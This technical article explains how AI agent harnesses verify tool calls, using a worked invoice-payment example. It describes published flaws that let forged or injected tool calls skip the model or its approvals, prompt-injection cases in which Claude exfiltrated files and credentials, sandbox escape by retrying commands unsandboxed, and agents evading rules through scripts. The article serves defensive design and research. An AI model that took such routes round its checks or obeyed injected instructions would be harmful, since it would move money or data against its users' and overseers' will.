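| The harness sends the same call twice | The authority has been used |

The digest covers only the arguments, so the harness has to compare the tool and destination separately. Each call also needs its own permission. If the model requests a search and a payment in one response, permission to search doesn't extend to the payment.

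Two copies of the harness might try to use the same authority at the same moment. Das prevents this with a single operation that marks the authority as used and that only one copy can complete. The mark comes before the payment. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the invoice stays unpaid, and Das forbids the harness to invoke the handler again when it restarts. If the mark came after the payment, a crash between them could make the harness pay twice. The drawback of Das's order is that, after a crash, somebody may have to ask the bank whether the money went out.

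The same rule applies to retries. After a connection failure, the harness may repeat the same call only if the authority is still unused and the digest is unchanged. Otherwise it has to fetch the original result or start a new request with a new approval.

Das's sample code leaves a small gap because it verifies the arguments and then passes the same object to the handler. A late hook or another thread that can still edit the object could change the amount after verification. The harness should make a private copy of the arguments, verify it and pass it to the handler.

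Das estimates that the extra work takes from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds, compared with 200 to 2,000 milliseconds for a model call. If the harness also has to fetch a policy, the check would take longer, and Das requires the harness to refuse the call if the fetch times out. The protocol protects only payments that pass through it. If other code in the same process holds the bank's credentials, that code can pay without an authority. Das therefore suggests giving the credentials to a separate process that does the final verification.

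Developers should treat the draft as a worked design rather than a standard. It has a single author and expires on 28 February 2027 unless someone renews it. Das notes that related ideas appear in an international patent application, and a company may want to check that application before copying the protocol closely.

### What a digest cannot detect

A digest would not have caught Saturday's credit note, because the arguments were the same on Monday. It also would not reveal a change to the bank account in the supplier's record. Expiry leaves less time for such changes, but even an approval that lasts ten minutes can be out of date.

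Das's protocol covers a few outside changes. The request carries version numbers for the company's policy, grants of authority and revocations, and the harness checks them at dispatch. If the company lowers its payment limit after the manager approves, a new policy number can invalidate the approval. For an agent that operates a browser, Das requires the digest to cover the form's values at submission, not the model's description of its click. If the web page has changed the amount since the approval, the digests differ.

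A developer can extend this to the ledger by adding the invoice's version number to the approved arguments. Suppose the ledger raises that number whenever anything about the invoice changes, and the manager approved version 7. Before contacting the bank, the handler runs this database command:

```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'paying'
WHERE id = 'A-17' AND status = 'open' AND version = 7;
```

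The credit note would have raised the version to 8, so the command would change no rows and the handler would stop. If two handlers run the command at once, only one finds the invoice open. The check and the change happen in one operation, so the ledger cannot change between them.

The handler still has to contact the bank afterwards, and the database can't include the bank's records in that operation. If someone has just paid the supplier through the bank's website, the ledger will show invoice A-17 as open until the company records the payment.

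## Can a tool run without a model having asked for it?

A harness can confirm that a payment matches its approval exactly and still pay an invoice that the model never asked to pay. When the harness dispatches `pay_invoice`, it has a tool name and some arguments. These usually come from a model's response, but the same data could come from a saved conversation, a web request or another program on the same machine. A simple dispatcher treats all of them alike:

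```python
def dispatch(call):
    handler = HANDLERS[call["name"]]
    return handler(**call["input"])
```

This code doesn't check a call's provenance (where the call came from), so anyone who can get data of the right shape to the dispatcher can pay an invoice. Instructions in the model's prompt can't prevent this, because the model isn't involved.

Developers sometimes run a tool without the model on purpose. *strands.event_loop.event_loop*, part of the code documentation for Strands Agents, an open-source framework from AWS, describes a way for the developer's own code to call a tool as an ordinary function. A developer who writes code to pay invoice A-17 has already decided to pay it. The call becomes a problem when it comes from someone who has no right to make that decision.

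Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented several flaws of this kind under the name CoreBreak at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026. The flaws affected products from AWS, Google and Vercel, but the conditions for exploiting them varied widely (The Hacker News, 2026).

### AWS: a tool call in the caller's message

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a harness in which AWS runs the agent loop for its customers. An application sends the conversation to the harness through an interface named InvokeHarness. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that if the last message in a request contained a tool-use block, the loop could dispatch the named tool without calling the model. In effect, the harness treated any such block as model output.

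The caller had to be an authenticated user and could run only the tools that the customer had configured on that harness. But suppose a company lets all its employees ask the agent about invoices, and relies on the system prompt to restrict payments to the accounts department. The login check wouldn't stop someone in sales from making a payment, and neither would the system prompt, because no model would read it.

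The flaw affected the service until July 31, 2026. AWS now rejects tool-use blocks that a caller puts in the final message, before the request reaches the loop. Customers don't have to change anything.

### Google: forged confirmations and user-written calls

Google fixed two separate flaws in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) framework in version 2.5.0 for Python, released on July 16, 2026.

One concerned approvals. A developer can mark an ADK tool as requiring confirmation, so that the call waits until a person approves it. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists three checks that ADK didn't make when a confirmation arrived:

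- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments matched the original call in the session history

ADK therefore treated a confirmation as proof that the agent had requested that exact call. A forged confirmation could have authorised a payment of 1,200 when the model had asked to pay 120. Google's patch added the missing checks. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists every version before the patch as affected.

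An attacker could forge a confirmation only by changing the session history or adding events to it. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, assuming that the attacker needs no privileges. That assumption fits an application that lets outsiders write to its sessions, but the risk is much lower if only the company's own server can do so.

The other flaw was in resumable mode, an optional setting that lets ADK continue an interrupted run. In this mode, ADK accepted function calls in user-written events and could run them as if they were the model's unfinished work. ADK now rejects function calls in user-written messages.

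According to The Hacker News, CVE-2026-18236 covers only the forged confirmations, and Google's release notes list the resumable-mode fix separately. The researchers said Google assigned a CVE number to the flaw in the default configuration but not to the one in resumable mode, which is optional. A company that upgrades to 2.5.0 gets both fixes. If it instead applies only the CVE patch to an older version, user-written calls could still run.

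### Vercel: another program in the sandbox

Vercel's AI SDK has packages that run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach. The host application, which runs outside the sandbox, can offer tools to the agent, and a relay passes the agent's requests to those tools.

The relay had to recognise which requests came from the agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the relay in the Codex and OpenCode packages accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. This check didn't establish which program had sent the request, so untrusted code in the sandbox could also use the host's tools.

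An attacker needed a Linux machine, an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code already running in the sandbox. Suppose a programmer asked the agent to update the company's invoice software, and the host offered `pay_invoice`. A malicious package installed during the build could have requested a payment while the model was working on something else.

Both flaws have a severity score of 6.3, lower than Google's, partly because the attacker must already have code running locally. But people use sandboxes to contain code they don't fully trust, so this condition is plausible.

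Vercel removed the check on the command line. The relay now accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, one-time authorisation for the same tool name and input. That authorisation comes from a model event that Vercel's software observed. The fixed versions are 1.0.29 for Codex and 1.0.28 for OpenCode. For anyone who can't upgrade, NVD suggests avoiding untrusted repositories and dependencies, or offering the agent only harmless host tools.

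Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces the Codex record, which names Codex in its title but mistakenly names the OpenCode package in its description. A developer who followed the description could upgrade the wrong package. The Hacker News compared both records with Vercel's advisories and confirmed that CVE-2026-64650 is the Codex flaw.

None of the advisories and CVE records that The Hacker News examined addressed whether anyone had used these flaws against a live system before the patches. Ingber and Ivgi said they had sent demonstration code to the vendors but had not published it.

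### Why an interrupted run needs to skip the model

A harness that pauses for approval can't prevent unrequested tool calls by running tools only immediately after a model response. Like OpenAI's Agents SDK, it has to run the call that a manager approved, because asking the model again could produce a call with a different amount.

Google's *Resume stopped agents* describes a run that completes tools A and B and then fails during tool C. When the run resumes, ADK restores the results of A and B from its event log and repeats the request for C. Google warns that a tool may therefore run more than once, which would be harmful for purchases, for example. The handler for `pay_invoice` should therefore check whether the invoice has already been paid.

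Such pauses are normal in office work. Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* mentions agents that handle invoice disputes and wait for the vendor to reply.

When a tool call in Strands' Python framework has to wait for a human answer, the agent saves the model's message and the results of any calls that have finished. On resuming, it runs only the calls that still lack a result. If the model requests a ledger lookup and a payment together, and only the payment needs approval, the lookup doesn't run again. The payment runs without another call to the model, using the harness's saved copy of the model's earlier request.

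### The dispute over Strands

Strands' Python code can also skip the model in a broader set of cases. If the latest message contains a tool call, the event loop runs it without calling the model first, whether or not the agent saved that message itself. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness uses Strands, which would explain the flaw in the AWS service. The fix to that service doesn't change how Strands behaves in other applications.

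In April 2026, a proposed change to Strands would have removed the shortcut on the grounds that outsiders could use it to inject tool calls. The proposal was closed on June 19 without being adopted, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the main version of the code on August 5.

The researchers regard the shortcut as a flaw. They say AWS told them that it is the customer's responsibility under the shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now includes the sentence "An agent treats its message history as trusted input" and adds that whoever writes a tool call at the end of that history chooses the tool and its arguments.

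AWS has a reasonable case if only the developer's code writes the history, because that code can already call any of the agent's tools directly and the shortcut gives it no new power. The case is weaker when an application accepts the history from a user's browser. A developer might reasonably expect a message to be input for the model, not a command that runs before the model reads it. AWS rejects such messages in its own service, where it knows they come from outside.

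Strands can already restore a message it saved before a pause, so approvals don't seem to depend on the broader shortcut. Removing the shortcut could still break applications that reload a history ending in an unfinished call. It would be safer to turn the shortcut off by default and let developers enable it for those histories.

In the meantime, an application can store the history where only its own code can write, and pass the employee's new request to the agent as plain text. If it has to accept history from a caller, it can use a Strands Agents function that removes tool calls from the end. The function repeats until the last message contains none, because deleting one message can expose another tool call before it. It would also remove a genuine unfinished call, so the agent couldn't resume from that point.

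Removing these calls doesn't make the rest of the history safe. A forged tool result might list 1,200 as owed by the company on invoice A-17. The model could then request a payment of 1,200, and that request would really have come from the model.

### Which checks still run when the model doesn't

Strands has separate hooks for model calls and tool calls. In its Python code as of March 2026, the hooks before and after a model call run only inside the function that calls the model. If a company put its payment check in either hook, skipping the model would skip the check too.

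Tool calls go through a separate executor. Strands Agents documents a hook, `BeforeToolCallEvent`, which runs before a tool does, and AWS re:Post's *Using Strands hooks to deterministically control your agent* shows how a Python program can use it to cancel a call. A check in this hook should still run when the loop skips the model. This follows from the code's structure but isn't explicitly guaranteed, so a developer should test it with a harmless tool.

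The other products offer fewer certainties:

| Where the call enters | Checks on prompts and model output | Hook before the tool | Check in the handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last message in Strands for Python | Don't run | Should run | Runs |
| Last message in AgentCore | Don't run | Unconfirmed | Runs |
| Forged confirmation in ADK | Don't cover the forged call | Unconfirmed | Runs |
| User-written call in ADK's resumable mode | Don't run | Unconfirmed | Runs |
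| Vercel's relay | Don't cover the relay request | Runs only if the hook is on the host | Runs |

If AgentCore uses Strands' executor, a hook there may behave as it does in Strands, but AWS says only that callers could bypass the model and "associated security controls". In Vercel's case, the untrusted program contacts the relay without going through the agent, so a hook inside Codex or OpenCode wouldn't run.

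Even when a hook runs, it may approve a forged call. A hook that compares payments with the ledger will refuse 1,200 for invoice A-17 but allow 120, whoever made the request. After the handler finishes, Strands adds the result to the history and continues the loop. The model would then receive a receipt for a payment it never requested.

### How a harness can establish that the model asked

AWS classified its flaw as insufficient input validation, while Google and Vercel classified theirs as incorrect authorisation. Roughly, input validation filters out suspicious calls, and authorisation requires evidence for each call.

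Rejecting tool calls written by the caller is the simpler approach. AWS uses it, and so does Google in resumable mode. It requires no keys or extra records, but the harness has to identify who wrote each message, which is easy when a request arrives from outside. If an attacker can write to the stored history and label a message as the model's, this filter won't reject a tool call in that message.

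Google's fix for confirmations compares each approval with the call in the session history. This stops someone from using an approval for a payment of 120 to authorize one of 1,200. But if an attacker could forge both the model's request and the confirmation, the two would match. An application that uses ADK therefore still has to protect its session history.

Vercel's relay avoids relying on the history by issuing an authorisation when the model makes a request. This simplified code isn't Vercel's, but it shows the idea:

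```python
requested = {}

def record(response):
    for call in response.tool_calls:
        text = json.dumps(call.input, sort_keys=True)
        requested[call.id] = (call.name, text, time.monotonic() + 30)

def dispatch(call_id, name, args):
    entry = requested.pop(call_id, None)
    text = json.dumps(args, sort_keys=True)
    if (entry is None or entry[:2] != (name, text)
            or time.monotonic() > entry[2]):
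        raise PermissionError("no matching request from the model")
    return HANDLERS[name](**json.loads(text))
```

The harness calls `record` only on responses it received from the model. When a tool request arrives, `dispatch` removes the matching entry, so each entry works only once. The request fails if it has no entry, if its arguments differ from those in the entry, or if the entry is more than 30 seconds old. Like the authority in Das's draft, each entry permits one exact call, but it is created by the model's request rather than a manager's approval. The `requested` table has to be stored where untrusted code can't write to it.

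Thirty seconds is long enough for a relay but too short for an approval that takes all weekend. The harness could store the entry for longer, or sign the approval request and let the user's browser keep it. In June 2026, Vercel strengthened its AI SDK against approvals forged by the client, and credited Anthropic's security team and its Claude model. The Hacker News reports that AI SDK 7 offers opt-in signed approvals and validates a tool's input again before resuming.

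The signature is an HMAC, a digest computed from the text and a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid one. If the signature covers the call's arguments, it won't match when the browser sends back an approval for a different amount. The server can detect the change without storing the pending call.

A signed approval remains valid if it is sent again, so each approval also needs an expiry date and the server needs a record of used approvals, as in Das's protocol.

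## Which actions do checks in the tool, at a gateway or in the operating system reach?

A forged or unrequested call can get past every check that runs before dispatch, but it still has to reach the tool to move any money. Developers can therefore place later checks in the handler, in the backend (the service that carries out the handler's request, such as a company payment service in front of the bank), at a gateway, or in the operating system.

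| Place | What a check can read when the agent pays invoice A-17 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Handler | "A-17", 120, any defaults, the supplier's bank account, the ledger | The conversation, unless the harness passes it on |
| Backend | The final payment request, the account that sent it, earlier payments | The conversation, and usually the tool's name |
| Gateway | The tool's name, "A-17", 120, the request's headers | Values the handler adds later, and calls that take another route |
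| Operating system | The program that is running, the files it opens, the addresses it contacts | The tool's name, the employee's request and, on an encrypted connection, the amount |

### The handler and the backend

The handler brings the model's arguments together with the company's own records:

```python
def pay_invoice(invoice_id, amount):
    invoice = ledger.get(invoice_id)
    if invoice.status != "open":
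        raise ValueError("This invoice is not open.")
    if amount != invoice.amount_due:
        raise ValueError(f"The amount due is {invoice.amount_due}.")
    bank.send(invoice.supplier_account, amount)
```

The supplier's bank account number never appears in the tool call, so a hook would have to look it up separately, and the number could change between that lookup and the payment. The handler can check the same account number that it sends to the bank.

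In some frameworks the tool is also the most practical place for a check. Apple's Foundation Models framework, for example, lets app developers give tools to a language model. Ravi, in *What is the proper way to intercept tool calls*, advises developers to put the approval inside the tool's `call` method. The method can do the work, throw an error so the model tries again, or return a request for confirmation as its result.

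A later reply in the same thread mentions `onToolCall`, a listener that the framework runs on tool calls. Another developer objected that an error thrown there ends the agent's whole turn, so refusing one payment would also stop the rest of the task. If the tool refuses the payment instead, it can return the refusal as an ordinary result, and the model can continue the task.

Ravi also suggests changing an invalid argument to the nearest valid value, but for a payment above the limit that would underpay the supplier.

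Mantel Group's *The Agent Tool Interceptor Pattern* describes a design that saves a call's validated arguments and runs the saved call once the user confirms. If the model had to repeat the call after confirmation, it might change an argument, such as the amount. The design requires a wrapper around every tool, which developers have to update whenever the tool's schema changes.

A handler usually has no information about why the model made a call. Matsuzaki explains in *Securing AI agents* that in Amazon Bedrock Agents, where AWS runs the agent loop, the function behind each tool receives only the current call's parameters. Matsuzaki tested an agent with a GitHub issue containing a hidden instruction to fetch a dummy password. A check in the tool's function could find the password in the tool's output, but it couldn't judge whether anyone had a reason to fetch it. In a harness that the developer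 controlled, a check with access to the whole conversation flagged the request before the tool ran.

Each of those conversation-level checks took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, and the six in the test together added over ten seconds. Datadog, which sells these checks, published the article on its blog, so the comparison isn't neutral. The handler can check an invoice's amount against the ledger without seeing the conversation, but it would still pay a genuine invoice that no employee had asked the agent to pay.

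Like a hook, a check in `pay_invoice` misses payments that take another route, such as a tool that a developer forgot to wrap (*Stop Means Stop*, 2026). *ZeroGate* (2026) lists other routes that an enforcing check has to cover: retries, other credentials, direct calls to a service's software library, shell subprocesses and background workers.

A backend can cover all of these if it alone holds the bank's credentials. The payment must then pass the backend's check whether it comes from the tool, the `bankpay` program or a script. *ZeroGate* recommends testing this by trying to contact the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then switching the check off and confirming that no other worker can perform the action. The paper's prototype would fail this test if a hostile party held its access token.

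### Gateways

A gateway receives the whole `tools/call` message, so it can apply one policy to many tools without changing their code. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) proposes sorting calls by whether their effects are reversible, and having gateways block irreversible calls unless they have higher authorisation. The gateway would let an agent look up invoice A-17, but could require a manager's approval to pay it.

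A gateway can check only the calls routed through it. A harness can contact an MCP server over HTTP, or it can start the server on the same machine and exchange messages with it through pipes (stdio). If a programmer installs the billing server locally and the harness uses stdio, calls to that server bypass a gateway that handles only HTTP. A script that contacts the bank directly also bypasses the gateway.

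The operating system can block some actions by tools that nobody wrapped in a check. *Stop Means Stop* describes network rules that let a tool's process connect out only through the check, so the system refuses a connection from an unwrapped tool. These rules cover only network traffic, so shared files, shared memory and messages between local programs need separate rules.

A gateway that checks only where a request is going can let harmful requests through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes such a failure in Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. Hidden instructions in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to that API with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The proxy had checked the destination but not whose account the request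 used. It now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

A company takes a similar risk if it lets its agent contact the bank's address. A rule that allows this contact permits a payment of 1,200 as well as one of 120, to any supplier.

### Sandboxes and kernel monitors

A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. A sandbox limits which of these operations succeed. A kernel monitor watches them and can sometimes stop them. On Linux, monitors often use eBPF, a mechanism for loading small programs into the kernel.

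If the agent pays with the shell command `bankpay A-17`, a kernel monitor can read the program's name and arguments, but if the payment goes through an encrypted connection from the billing server, the monitor can detect only that a process contacted the bank. According to the specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), monitoring at this level can enforce fixed bans on addresses, files and system calls, but can't determine whether an action fits what the user asked for.

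What a sandbox covers also depends on which processes run inside it. The one built into Claude Code covers shell commands and the processes they start, while Anthropic leaves file tools, MCP servers and hooks outside it:

| How the agent pays | Does the built-in sandbox limit it? |
|---|---|
| `bankpay A-17` in the shell | Yes, it can't reach the bank unless someone allows the address |
| A script that runs `bankpay` | Yes, with the same limits |
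| `pay_invoice` on an MCP server | No |

The sandbox is off by default. If a missing package keeps it from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has set `failIfUnavailable`. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. A permission rule that allows `bankpay` also allows the retry, so the payment could go through with no sandbox and no prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the retry. To isolate file tools and local MCP servers too, developers can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

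Codex makes a similar distinction between what a command can do and when a person must approve it. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands had no network access by default, and the optional rules about allowed addresses also applied to scripts and subprocesses. Even with automatic approval reviews on, actions that stayed inside the sandbox got no extra review. Once someone allowed the bank's address, a script could therefore pay invoices without a review of each payment.

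### One approved call, many payments

A hook or an approval prompt covers one tool call, but a shell command can do any number of things:

```bash
for id in $(cat due.txt); do bankpay "$id"; done
```

The harness handles this as a single call. The number of payments depends on the contents of `due.txt`, which aren't in the command. If the agent saves the loop as `month_end.sh` and then runs that file, the command that runs it doesn't include the name `bankpay` either.

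Such calls are normal. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had only a shell on two sets of office tasks. In a simulated software company, the median call contained four commands, and 94.3% of calls combined commands or used other compound forms, such as several lines. In banking, consulting and legal tasks, the median was 1.5 commands, but the typical call was 12 lines long because agents often embedded whole programs. Two thirds of those calls contained markers of loops or conditions.

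Removing the shell would make calls easier to check but make agents worse at their tasks. Agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on the software company's tasks than agents with a catalogue of separate tools, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the professional tasks. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens.

Mak and colleagues tested a compromise called programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that can act only through an approved catalogue of tools. One program could call `pay_invoice` for every invoice due, and a check inside the tool would run on each call. Agents with this interface scored lower than those with a shell in every comparison. They recommend programmatic tool calling where rules require a fixed catalogue, and a shell where the company can isolate whatever the agent runs.

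### ActPlane: following a script into the kernel

A kernel monitor can follow a script's actions after the tool call has started. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built one for coding agents, after noting that checks on tool calls miss a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. It works like this:

1. A person or an agent writes rules in a small language, and a compiler prepares them for eBPF programs in the kernel.
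2. The kernel attaches a label to the agent's process. Every process it starts inherits the label, and so do the files that those processes write.
3. When a labelled process does something that a rule covers, ActPlane blocks the operation, kills the process or only sends a notice.
4. The harness passes the rule's stated reason to the model, so that it can try something else.

Modelled on the published examples, a rule for payments might read:

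```text
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule ledger-first:
  block exec "bankpay"
  if AGENT unless after exec "check_ledger" exits 0
  because "Run check_ledger before paying."
```

This would stop `bankpay` inside `month_end.sh` as well as in a direct command. `block` suits payments better than `kill` because it refuses the operation beforehand, whereas `kill` ends the process only afterwards. However, one successful run of `check_ledger` would allow every later payment, including one for a different invoice. The rule would also miss a script that contacted the bank without `bankpay`, although ActPlane could apply a separate rule to the network connection.

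An agent can add its own rules while it works, but it can't weaken those an administrator loaded before it started, even if instructions in an email lead it to try.

Zheng and colleagues compared five systems on 190 recorded tasks built from 38 rules in real software projects. The agent broke a rule in 114 tasks, either directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless, and complied in the other 76. The first three systems in the table work at the level of tool calls.

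| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant tasks handled correctly (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns, as in many hooks | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A violation counts as resolved only if the agent goes on to comply, which is why ActPlane did poorly when it gave the agent no explanations. That version detected 75.4% of violations, almost as many as the full version's 77.2%, but the agent received only a refusal and seldom found a permitted way to continue. Detection rates are more useful for payments, because the refusal already protects the money. The three tool-level systems detected 34% to 40% of violations.

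The advantage came mainly from scripts and disguised files, where the tool-level systems could not follow the action. All five performed about equally on direct violations. The team designed the test to include these indirect routes, so the overall percentages depend on how common such routes are in practice. A language model judged the outcomes, but people who checked a sample agreed with it. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant tasks, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

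A second test used 361 office and personal tasks that instruct an agent to do something harmful. Without ActPlane, 106 ended unsafely. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, or 74%, with rules that another agent wrote from the task descriptions alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

Some of the 28 failures involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. Others involved changes inside a separate service, such as an upload or a database update. For example, if the agent asks a payment service in another container to pay invoice A-17, the ledger entry changes inside that service, outside the processes that ActPlane follows.

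ActPlane added little overhead. It slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and a much heavier software build by up to 8.4% with 100 rules. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

### guardscope: fifteen paths and eight placements

The most direct attempt to compare these places comes from Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and eight placements for a control:

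- no control
- a gateway for HTTP tool calls
- the same gateway, with other network access blocked
- a gateway for all tool servers, with other network access blocked
- the harness's own permission checks
- those checks plus an HTTP gateway
- a policy engine inside the harness process
- a control in the kernel

They used each placement's design to work out which paths it could check. The table covers four of the eight. The "Harness" column also applies to the policy engine and to the harness checks combined with a gateway.

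| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tool servers | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Subprocess that ends with the call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
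| Tool call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call to a local server through pipes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call over another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call made inside another tool | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job given to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Background process that outlives the call | No | No | No | Yes |
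| Effect from the model's text, with no tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| MCP request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

In principle, harness checks cover five paths and the kernel covers 13. Five of those 13 escape every other placement. One of these is a scheduled job. If an agent scheduled `bankpay` to run at midnight, no harness check would run when the payment was made. A kernel control would catch it only if it also watched the scheduler's processes.

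Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the other placements gives a check more information but no extra coverage. That is right for those five paths, but their table seems too pessimistic elsewhere. An HTTP gateway may catch a tool call made inside another tool, yet the table has "No" for harness checks combined with an HTTP gateway on the same path.

They then tested all eight placements. A control's own log can't reveal the actions it missed, so they used Tracee, a separate eBPF sensor, to record what reached the kernel. Each test ran as follows:

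1. Start the harness and the control, and confirm that the control refuses an action it is supposed to refuse.
2. Replay 15 fixed actions through the harness, with no language model involved.
3. Compare the control's log with the kernel's record.
4. Classify each action as checked, as prevented by something outside the policy (such as a network block), or as bypassed, meaning that it took effect with no check.

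The main tests used a harness called Pi. Pi's permission checks and Microsoft's gateway together covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions (file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to credentials) took effect unchecked.

ActPlane was the kernel control, and its results were almost the opposite. It allowed six actions, stopped one by killing a new process, and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. The other miss was a message sent over UDP, a protocol that doesn't need an open connection. ActPlane's documentation already listed this gap. The two sets of results suggest that running both controls would have left only the UDP message unchecked, but none of the eight placements combines them.

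The kernel position should be able to check tool calls over HTTP and through pipes, but ActPlane checked none when measured, because a kernel control covers only the channels for which it has a working hook. The 13 paths derived for this position are therefore a maximum, and an actual product may cover far fewer.

ActPlane also failed to load on two of the Linux kernels the team tried. On the version where it worked, it ran in a mode that, judging by Zheng and colleagues' description, can observe actions and kill processes but can't block an action beforehand. The test therefore probably provides little evidence of how well ActPlane blocks actions.

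The 15 test actions use only four of the 15 paths, and the answers for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The researchers developed the list of paths in discussions with two language models and haven't shown that it is complete. They also chose the test actions, so eight out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often a real agent avoids its checks.

The table lists subprocesses as covered by harness checks, but every new process in the test bypassed those checks. The paper doesn't count subprocesses among its four tested paths, so these processes apparently started from the harness's own code without a tool call. If so, the result doesn't show that a hook would miss `bankpay` in an ordinary shell call.

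Finally, guardscope measures coverage rather than security. A payment of 1,200 counts as checked if a badly written policy approves it.

### Does a hook miss file edits?

The guardscope list gives a file edit in Claude Code as its example of an operation by the harness process itself, and marks harness checks "No" for that path. But a `PreToolUse` hook runs before each call to `Edit` or `Write`, except where matchers and settings leave gaps that Anthropic documents. Permission rules also apply before these tools run, as the University of Vermont documents, and in Manual mode the user gets a prompt.

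Both descriptions are correct because they concern different events. The hook checks the call, which contains a path and the new text. Claude Code then opens the file and writes to it, and no harness check covers this second step.

Usually the two steps match. They can differ if the path is a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. A hook might approve an edit to `notes.txt`, while the operating system follows the link and changes `limits.py`. Anthropic warns that, for the folders Cowork may use, the software has to resolve links before it validates a path, or a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. A hook should do the same. A kernel rule that protects `limits.py` would apply to the file operation itself, but it couldn't check whether an employee had asked for the new limit.

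Hooks on edits are therefore still worth keeping despite the unchecked file writes in guardscope's results, but those writes are another reason to store the payment limit where the agent can't change it.

### Enforcing in the tool or enforcing around it

The argument for enforcing checks in the tool or its backend is that only they can decide whether a payment is correct, because they have the final amount, the supplier's account and the current ledger. A backend that holds the only bank credentials also applies the same checks to every call, including forged calls and calls from scripts or from a harness whose hooks have failed. The checking code can be short enough to review completely, as Anderson's reference monitor required.

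However, somebody has to write a check for each tool, and the company can add one only to a service it controls, which rules out a supplier's remote server. Moving the bank credentials out of the agent's reach may also mean rebuilding programs such as `bankpay`. Many harmful actions, such as deleting local files or copying private ones, don't go through a backend that could stop them.

Sandboxing restricts even actions that nobody foresaw. In a test in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the checks on the model's behaviour had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented this.

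A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts people have to answer. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they received more of them. The shell sandbox cut prompts by 84%. An employee who gets five prompts a day is more likely to notice a payment of 1,200 than an employee who gets fifty.

The drawbacks are mostly practical. Anthropic lists common tools that fail inside the sandbox, including Docker and many database clients, and any tool exempted from the sandbox runs with the user's full access. When Cowork ran its entire agent inside a virtual machine, any start-up failure made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

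*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that built-in sandboxes run to thousands of lines of code, and that some large projects choose not to have one. One project argues that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most people who use coding agents don't run a sandbox, although it describes the evidence as anecdotal.

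Some designs combine the two approaches. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's tools run in a container that has no route to the outside. When a guard approves a web request, the harness sends it from outside the container. A script that ran `bankpay` inside the container therefore could not reach the bank, and a payment could leave only through a request that the guard had read.

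*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes adjusting the kernel's limits for each call. Before the tool's process starts, the system evaluates the call, including who made it and where its data came from, works out which operations the tool needs, and sets the kernel to refuse the rest. For `pay_invoice`, the kernel could permit a connection to the payment service and nothing else. A faulty handler could not send the invoice to another address, but it could still request a payment of 1,200, and only a comparison with the ledger would catch the error.

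## How well do checks before execution work when measured?

A check can fail to stop a bad payment because the payment takes a route the check doesn't cover, or because the check wrongly approves the call. The guardscope study measured only the first kind of failure. Most other studies measure only the second, by giving the check every call and counting its mistakes.

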